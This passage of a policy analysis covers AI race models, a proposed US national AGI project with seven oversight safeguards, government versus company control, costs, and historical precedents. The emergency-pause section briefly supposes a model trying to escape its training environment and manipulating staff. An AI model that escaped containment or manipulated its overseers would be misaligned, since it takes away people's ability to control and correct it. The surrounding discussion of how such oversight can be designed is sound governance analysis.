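| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. When two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, halving enmity removes the danger entirely. So does doubling *µ*, because a team then gains less by cutting corners. Knowing about capabilities increases the danger in every column, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Teams that know nothing have no particular reason to think they are weak or that a rival is close behind.

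Having fewer teams isn't always safer. If teams know only their own capability, with *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams but 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in this case, and the most capable of five teams is less likely to be weak than the most capable of two.

These percentages are not forecasts. The calculation also assumes that any team can be completely safe if it is willing to go slowly enough, which strongly favours a single project. Under this assumption, a team with no rivals would choose *s* = 1 and face no danger. But if nobody knows how to align AGI and the best achievable safety level is 0.6, a single project that takes every precaution still has a 40% chance of disaster.

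In the model, the teams also understand the danger perfectly and care about it. A government that didn't believe misalignment was a real danger would cut corners on safety even without a rival. The model doesn't include time either, so it can't show whether a slower race would give researchers time to raise the best achievable level of safety.

### Whether a national project would remove the race

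An American project would end the race between American companies, but not the race with China. If four American teams and one Chinese team were racing, merging the American teams would leave two competitors. With full enmity and no information, the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 50%.

This assumes that enmity stays the same when governments take over. Executives at OpenAI and Google would probably rather lose to each other than see a disaster, while two governments with nuclear weapons might see a rival's AGI as a threat to their survival. Suppose enmity is 0.5 among the five teams and rises to 1 when they are merged into two government projects. If the teams have no information about capabilities, the chance of disaster falls only from 60% to 50%. If they all know one another's capabilities, the merger leaves it at about 67%.

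A merger can increase the danger if enmity between the teams starts out low. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the danger depends only on enmity multiplied by the number of teams (*e* × *n*), so two teams with an enmity of 1 are as dangerous as five with an enmity of 0.4. If the five teams' enmity were below 0.4, merging them into two and alarming China enough to raise enmity to 1 would make a disaster more likely.

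The best answer to this is that a merger would also increase the lead. The combined project would have the compute and staff of every American laboratory, whereas in the model each team's capability is random regardless of the team's size. At full enmity, if the merger raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.6 and both sides knew it, the leader's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.6 and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 40%.

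China, whose government already has a great deal of control over its laboratories, could respond by merging them. Barnett and Scher also expect that other countries might threaten to sabotage an American project. Their list of ways the project could fail includes a Russian threat of nuclear war if the United States tries to have AI rapidly improve itself. Bostrom rightly replies that America's rivals have reasons to pursue AGI under any system, though he agrees that a national project would give them stronger ones.

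Mistaken intelligence could cause the project to waste its lead. If its leaders were 0.6 ahead but believed they were 0.2 ahead, they would needlessly choose a safety level of 0.2. Hastings-Woodhouse warns of this mistake. Several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed its lack of caution on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress, and the project accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 caused a panic about Chinese progress, although later analysis suggested that observers could have predicted its performance from existing trends.

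One advantage of moving the race to governments is that they can sign treaties. Trump and Xi could agree to pause two national projects more easily than they could get a dozen companies to pause voluntarily. But they could also regulate those companies and then make the same agreement. Either way, each side would need a way to check that the other was complying, which their talks in November 2026 didn't produce.

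### Seven safeguards for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say whether the United States should have a single project. She asks how to make one less dangerous if it happens, and proposes seven safeguards based partly on interviews with experts:

| Safeguard | How it would work | How officials could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Staff report test results at regular intervals, after large increases in compute and when a model shows a listed ability | Ignore the reports or punish the staff |
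| Pauses | Any technical employee can stop a training run, and longer pauses need senior approval | Restart the run too soon |
| Oversight board | Independent experts approve or block training and internal use of models | Appoint allies or disobey the board |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work while another estimates the chance of catastrophe | Withhold records or replace the auditors |
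| Intelligence and crisis planning | A separate office tracks foreign progress and plans for emergencies | Exaggerate foreign progress |
| Verification | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with AI treaties | Refuse to sign a treaty or admit inspectors |
| Limits on automated research | The board limits how much AI can speed up the project's research | Hide how much work AI is doing |

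The emergency pause is the simplest of these. An engineer who saw a model trying to escape its training environment would call a senior duty officer, who would stop the run. The officer would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the engineer would have to justify the pause to the audit and risk teams. If they couldn't resolve the matter, the board would decide. Toyota uses a similar rule in its factories, where any worker can stop the production line.

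This safeguard depends little on the government's good faith in the first hour, because the run stops before any official has considered the matter, but it depends on that good faith much more afterward. An engineer who expects to lose their job for a false alarm might also never make the call. Hastings-Woodhouse would let staff raise concerns anonymously through a representative, but she reports that retaliation has occasionally happened in agencies with similar channels, and that it is unclear whether existing whistleblower law covers them.

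The intelligence office relies most heavily on good faith. Its estimates would be secret, and leaders who wanted more money or fewer pauses would have reason to prefer alarming ones. Separating the office from the teams that build AGI would help, but both would still answer to the same president. The risk monitoring team has a similar weakness, and no one has a reliable way to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

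Verification depends least on a single government project, because other countries could help develop the technology and wouldn't have to rely on the US government's word for the results. Verification is technically difficult because a computation that breaks a treaty leaves no physical trace in a data centre, whereas inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. One option is to build controls into the chips, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concentrated work.

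The limits on automated research would be among the hardest to enforce. If AI made the project's research 30 times faster, people might need to do at least 30 times as much checking to keep up, so she wants a firm limit on the speed-up. Leaders who feared that China had no such limit would be tempted to raise theirs.

The board is the most important safeguard, since several of the others rely on it. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give it binding legal power. She suggests copying the appointment rules of the board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can come from one party. A president could still choose compliant experts, leave seats empty or ignore the board's orders, and secrecy would make it harder for courts and voters to notice. But ignoring a binding order would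 break the law, which is riskier for a president than ignoring advice.

Before each major step, such as training a new model or using it inside the project, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a model much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time, even if China seemed to be catching up.

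She wants to require a supermajority for the most consequential decisions, including restarting training after a pause. If that meant two-thirds of a five-member board, four members would have to agree, so the three from the president's party couldn't restart training by themselves.

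## Whether the balance between governments and companies will last

Companies will probably keep building the most capable AI models for the next few years, while governments gain more say over how companies test, release and use them. Companies spend far more on AI than any government seems ready to spend, and a government can already get much of what it wants by buying a model or blocking one. A war or a disaster caused by AI could change this quickly. The United States and China are likely to stay ahead of other countries, though it is less certain which of the two will lead.

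### How the cases compare

Two of the nine cases below, government shares in AI companies and a single national project, are only proposals.

| Case | State's role | Money | Legal power | Result | Effect on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Funder, customer, builder of narrow models | Over $5bn, little of it clearly new | Executive order | Too early to judge | Small |
| China and its companies | Shareholder, funder, gatekeeper | $184bn from guidance funds, 2000–23, on a broad definition of AI | Model registration, bans on travel and foreign sales | Companies build the leading models | Mixed |
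| UAE | Builder, shareholder | No reliable total | Controls the builders but needs US chip licences | Open models, well behind the frontier | Helpful to researchers |
| South Korea | Funder, planned shareholder | $3.5bn of public money for its new project | Sets the contest's rules | Three teams left, none at the frontier | Small |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Customer, gatekeeper | Contract worth up to $200m | Supply-chain risk designation | Claude excluded from Pentagon systems | Probably harmful |
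| Claude Fable 5 | Gatekeeper, evaluator | $10m–15m a year for CAISI | Export-control letter of doubtful legality | Model offline for about 18 days | Mixed |
| Shares in AI companies | Shareholder | $43bn–70bn for 5% of OpenAI | Company consent or a new law | No deal | Could weaken regulation |
| UK AI Security Institute | Evaluator, funder | £66m a year | None over access | Over 30 models tested | Small benefit |
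| Single national project | Builder | Perhaps $120bn a year | Disputed | Not started | Uncertain |

No state body built a frontier model in any of the seven real cases. Even the Chinese government, which has the most power over its companies, leaves building the best models to Alibaba, DeepSeek and their rivals.

The cases also show that a government can have a large effect without spending much. The letter that took Claude Fable 5 offline cost almost nothing, yet it affected a frontier model more than the Genesis Mission's $5 billion has so far. China's strongest interventions, such as undoing Meta's purchase of Manus, were also prohibitions that cost little. The US and Chinese governments can each stop a leading company at home, but neither has shown that it could replace one.

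Companies' options for responding differ much more. Anthropic sued the Pentagon, won one of its two cases and kept criticising the government in public. Two of Manus's founders could not leave China during the investigation.

Most of the benefit for alignment came from bodies that could study models but not punish anyone, such as the British institute. The harm came mainly from officials who used strong powers without clear rules, giving companies a reason to say less about their models' limits and flaws. Nine cases are too few to prove a pattern, but they suggest that a new power to block models would do less damage if companies knew in advance when the government would use it.

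### What an Apollo-sized AI project would cost

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4% of American GDP in their most expensive years, 1946 and 1966, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Barnett and Scher give a slightly higher figure, half a percent. The difference may come from which spending is counted as Apollo's, because NASA's whole budget in 1966 was one and a half times Apollo's.

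In today's $30 trillion economy, 0.4% would be $120 billion a year. That is 36 times what federal agencies requested for AI research in fiscal 2025, but Congress has paid for projects on this scale before. It would be about 1.7% of the roughly $7 trillion the federal government now spends each year. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project took 1% of federal spending and Apollo took 2.2%.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other lasting assets. That is about 2.4% of an American GDP of $30 trillion, or six times the Apollo programme's share. GDP is probably somewhat larger now, since BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows it growing at an annual rate of 6.2% in current dollars. Even at $33 trillion, the companies' plans would be five and a half times the Apollo share.

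The four companies' latest spending plans, listed in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), total $720–740 billion. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Together they spent over $210 billion between July and September. The whole Apollo programme, over 14 years, cost about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, or roughly $150 billion at today's prices.

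The four companies' combined capital expenditure of $725 billion a year is not an estimate of what an AGI project would cost. The companies are building separate sets of data centres, and much of the equipment is used to answer customers' questions, store other firms' data or choose advertisements. Amazon's figure also includes warehouses. But capital expenditure leaves out researchers' salaries, and OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the four, although they rent a great deal of compute from them.

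A government might therefore be able to train a frontier model for $120 billion a year or less. Staying ahead would be harder, because its competitors could keep outspending it unless it also took control of their chips.

### Why companies are likely to keep building the leading models

The largest companies can pay for most of this from their existing businesses. The four companies and Oracle generated about $199 billion in cash from operations in their latest quarter and spent $230 billion on property and equipment, according to figures in PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. They had to cover the difference from reserves or investors, but a government department would first need a legislature's approval to spend this much.

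Governments also have the easier option of buying AI from private companies. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million over two years, less than an Apollo-sized project would spend in a day. When the two sides fell out, the Pentagon reached an agreement with OpenAI within hours. The Cairo Review expects American AI companies to become more like defence contractors, with private owners, security clearances, mandatory reporting and a duty to serve the government first in a crisis. This seems right, since the United States has bought fighter aircraft from private companies for decades and seen little need to own those companies.

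Seizing a company would be very expensive and legally difficult. The US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes, which normally means the market price. Buying Anthropic at its first closing price and OpenAI at the valuation it was seeking would cost $3.15 trillion, enough to pay for an Apollo-sized project for 26 years. A president would also need legal authority. In 1952 the Supreme Court made President Truman give back the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War, because Congress had never given him that power.

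After paying $3.15 trillion, the government still couldn't make the researchers stay. Many of them could get another job within days, possibly abroad. China has dealt with this problem by restricting travel, but American courts probably wouldn't let Washington do the same to ordinary engineers.

Chips give both governments and companies power. The US government can cut off foreign buyers, but it depends on Nvidia and TSMC for its own supply, and private cloud companies run most of the large data centres. The Cairo Review suggests that these cloud companies could become something like regulators, since Amazon's warning about Fable led to the model's suspension. But Amazon would have a conflict of interest in this role because it sells AI itself.

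The companies also have political influence. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions behind the September White House accord and circulated some of its language, according to a Semafor report cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally gave $25 million to a political fund allied with Trump in 2025. This influence can disappear after an election, so it protects the companies less reliably than their money does.

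### What could give governments more control

Investors are already worried that spending has gone too far. In Bank of America's November 2026 survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to spend more. Customers are more confident. None of the 180 technology executives at large American companies surveyed by PYMNTS Intelligence between May and July planned to cut their AI budget.

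A fall in investment wouldn't by itself put governments ahead. The four companies could cut their spending by 80% and still spend more than $120 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic are more vulnerable because they rely on outside money, and either could need a rescue if investors lost confidence.

Kalash argues that governments should rule out automatic rescues. He says that in return for public support, they should ask for guarantees of continued service to public bodies, and for a third party to hold copies of a developer's safety documents or essential parts of its models. Agreeing on these terms early would be wise, because a developer close to bankruptcy might cut its safety staff first and would be unable to plan an orderly handover.

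A serious accident could bring faster change. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could create enough support to overcome President Trump's opposition to AI regulation (AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, 2026). But the main federal response to the Hugging Face attack was a voluntary accord. A much stronger response would probably require deaths, or a long failure of a power grid or payment system.

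Governments could find that buying models doesn't meet their military needs. When the Pentagon contracts for Claude, it gets a product similar to one a bank can buy. If a model gave its owner a clear advantage in war, generals would want to keep it from everyone else, which would conflict directly with the developer's commercial interests.

The Cairo Review lists events that could push each government towards taking control. In the United States, they include a Chinese breakthrough, military dependence on frontier models and a major training run that officials learn about too late. In China, they include a crisis over Taiwan, an indispensable company that resists instructions and evidence that American developers have crossed a dangerous threshold.

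So each government could tighten its control of AI companies in response to the other. The Cairo Review says that Chinese analysts already treat the Pentagon dispute, and the presence of Anthropic's engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that Washington won't let private safety rules limit its security policy. If Beijing then tightened its control of DeepSeek, American officials would have a new argument for tightening control of American companies. Barnett and Scher describe another possibility, in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. These threats could slow development without nationalization, but Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high.

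### The calls to slow development

AI companies have begun to ask for more coordination. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of development, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed on its own to having the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and said OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. A few days later Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat.

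A company can give outside evaluators access without anyone's permission, but coordinating the pace of AI development across companies probably requires a government. Competitors that agree to hold back products could break antitrust law, and any company that ignored the agreement would gain customers from those that kept it. A law could exempt safety agreements from antitrust rules or set the same limits for every company.

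A slower race would protect the leading companies' position and reduce their costs. Their warnings may still be true, but this is a good reason for public officials to write the terms. The September accord is a poor model in this respect.

Some campaigners want to go much further. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report, describes a new group, Irreplaceable, that wants to halt all frontier AI development and has modelled its campaign on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

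### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans, according to Franzen. AI seems to have mattered to voters. In one exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

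AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that Trump has promised to veto the new majority's bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If Democrats lost none of their own Senate seats, they will have about 54 of 100 and would need around 13 Republicans. Hearings are therefore likely to come before laws. Democrats will be able to make executives testify under oath, hold up the president's nominees and bargain over budgets. Mills suggests they could also add AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year, which would make a veto harder for Trump.

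Among the pending bills, the FRONTIER Act is the most interesting for alignment. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in June, and it has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require independent audits and reports of AI incidents, and it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". That power would cover dangerous models that a company hasn't released, and it would give the government a clearer basis for emergency action than the export rules it used against Fable.

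Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress created a new safety agency. According to Crowell & Moring, their bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research. Companies already use models for that, so the bill might cover existing systems, depending on how its criteria combine.

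Neither bill would make the government an owner or builder of AI. The election has mainly increased the chance that Congress will strengthen the federal government's powers as a gatekeeper and evaluator. Agreement between the parties is possible, since the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that deals partly with the cost of supplying electricity to data centres. But lower electricity bills are easier to agree on than limits on frontier models, and WPXI reports that lawmakers haven't settled the core ideas of an AI safety law or whether it should override state laws.

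### Railways, nuclear power and space launch

American railway companies set up a voluntary board to coordinate their trains after the United States entered the First World War in April 1917. It failed, partly because the companies were competitors and antitrust law limited how far they could pool their traffic. Loaded freight cars jammed the lines to the eastern ports. President Wilson took control of the railways that December under a 1916 law. The government ran them as one system, paid the owners rent based on their earlier profits and lost more than $1 billion. It returned them to their owners in March 1920, under stronger regulation.

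Wilson's takeover of the railways is a useful comparison with the calls to pace AI because a voluntary board had failed first. It also shows that a government can take over an industry's operations without buying it. But the railways were a mature technology, and Wilson wanted more trains to run. A government that took over AI companies because it feared their models might want the companies to do less, and a laboratory returned to its owners after two years would probably be far behind its competitors.

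Nuclear power began under state control. Congress created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1946 to take over from the Manhattan Project, and gave it a monopoly on material that could fuel a bomb. A 1954 law let private companies build and run reactors under licence. The commission then had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, until Congress split these jobs between two agencies in 1974.

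Like nuclear technology, AI has both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department promotes AI exports while testing models, a conflict similar to that of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974. That split is a good precedent for giving AI testing to a separate agency. The history is less helpful as a guide to nationalization, because the government built the nuclear industry and didn't have to take it from anyone. It could also control the industry through a scarce material, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them.

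Space launch moved towards companies more gradually. The US government paid for Apollo, and NASA directed the contractors that built the rockets. In 1984 Congress set up a licensing system for private launches. NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011 and then paid Russia to carry its astronauts until SpaceX took over in 2020.

Spaceflight is probably the closest of the three precedents. In both spaceflight and AI, the state funded the early work, companies learned to do it better, and the government became a customer that relied on a few suppliers. NASA's nine years of buying seats on Russian spacecraft also show how hard it is to recover an ability after giving it up. But government contracts supported SpaceX when it was small, while AI companies earn most of their money from private customers. The US government therefore has less bargaining power over Anthropic than NASA had over SpaceX.

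None of these industries moved permanently from companies to the state. But Britain nationalised its railways in 1948 and kept them for more than 40 years. Its government had been elected on a promise to do this, whereas no American president has promised to nationalise AI.

### Whether the United States and China will stay ahead

Other countries are unlikely to catch up soon, mainly because they have less compute. The four American companies plan capital expenditure of about $2 billion a day. In six days they would spend as much as the full cost of South Korea's frontier project, about $12 billion including private money, and in less than two weeks as much as the €20 billion fund for Europe's AI gigafactories.

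Cheaper training methods could help smaller countries, but the leaders would use them too, and they have far more compute. Allied countries could combine their budgets and researchers, though they would have to agree on where to put the data centres and who could use the model. A war over Taiwan could remove much of the world's supply of advanced chips. This would hurt the American companies badly, but it wouldn't give South Korea or France a supply of their own.

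The American lead over China is much less secure. If it is only four to seven months, as the British institute's cyber tests suggest, a six-month American pause could use up most of it unless China paused too. This risk explains why Amodei's proposal includes cooperation between countries. It isn't a decisive argument against a pause, because a short lead is worth little if nobody can control the resulting model.

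American controls could also help China gain users without building better models. The Cairo Review argues that the Fable order made open Chinese models more attractive abroad, because a customer who has downloaded one doesn't have to worry that Washington will suddenly cut off access. Smaller countries can use these models too, so being unable to build a frontier model puts them at less of a disadvantage than if every good model were closed.

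### Predictions and signs of a shift

Most published predictions about nationalization don't give probabilities, so they are hard to score. In May 2025 Barnett and Scher wrote that they had seen no credible account of how lightly regulated private development could remain stable. The Cairo Review judged in mid-2026 that the United States wasn't close to formal nationalization but that softer forms were already under way. In July 2026 Kalash called the seizure of a leading company unlikely in most democracies, though he counts subsidies, government purchases and export controls as steps in a nationalization that has already begun. That definition is too broad to be much use, because American farming would also meet most of its criteria.

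Predictions with dates are easier to check. Aschenbrenner's prediction of a single American project by 2027 or 2028 could still come true. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. State investors bought stakes in DeepSeek that year, but its founder kept control and the leading companies remained separate.

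For national leads, the clearest date is China's 2030 target, which is a goal rather than a forecast.

Several events would be good evidence that the balance was changing:

| Event | What it would mean | When it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Congress lets officials suspend a model that a company uses only internally | The state controls development as well as release | From January 2027 |
| A president uses the Defense Production Act to take compute or demand a retrained model | The state directs frontier research | Most likely during a war or crisis |
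| A government gets a veto or a right to inside information in a leading developer | Public shares bring real control | After a deal or a new law |
| A leading developer asks for a public rescue | Private money is no longer enough | After a sharp fall in investment |
| Beijing merges the research teams of DeepSeek and Alibaba | China moves from steering companies to running a project | Perhaps in response to an American project |
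| A model from a third country matches the best American and Chinese ones in independent tests | The two countries' joint lead is ending | After South Korea's frontier project starts in March 2027, at the earliest |

The most important shift might not be public at first. A government could direct a company's research through a classified contract without changing the company's owners, name or products. Outsiders might notice only indirect signs, such as senior researchers who stop publishing or a large data centre with no known customers.
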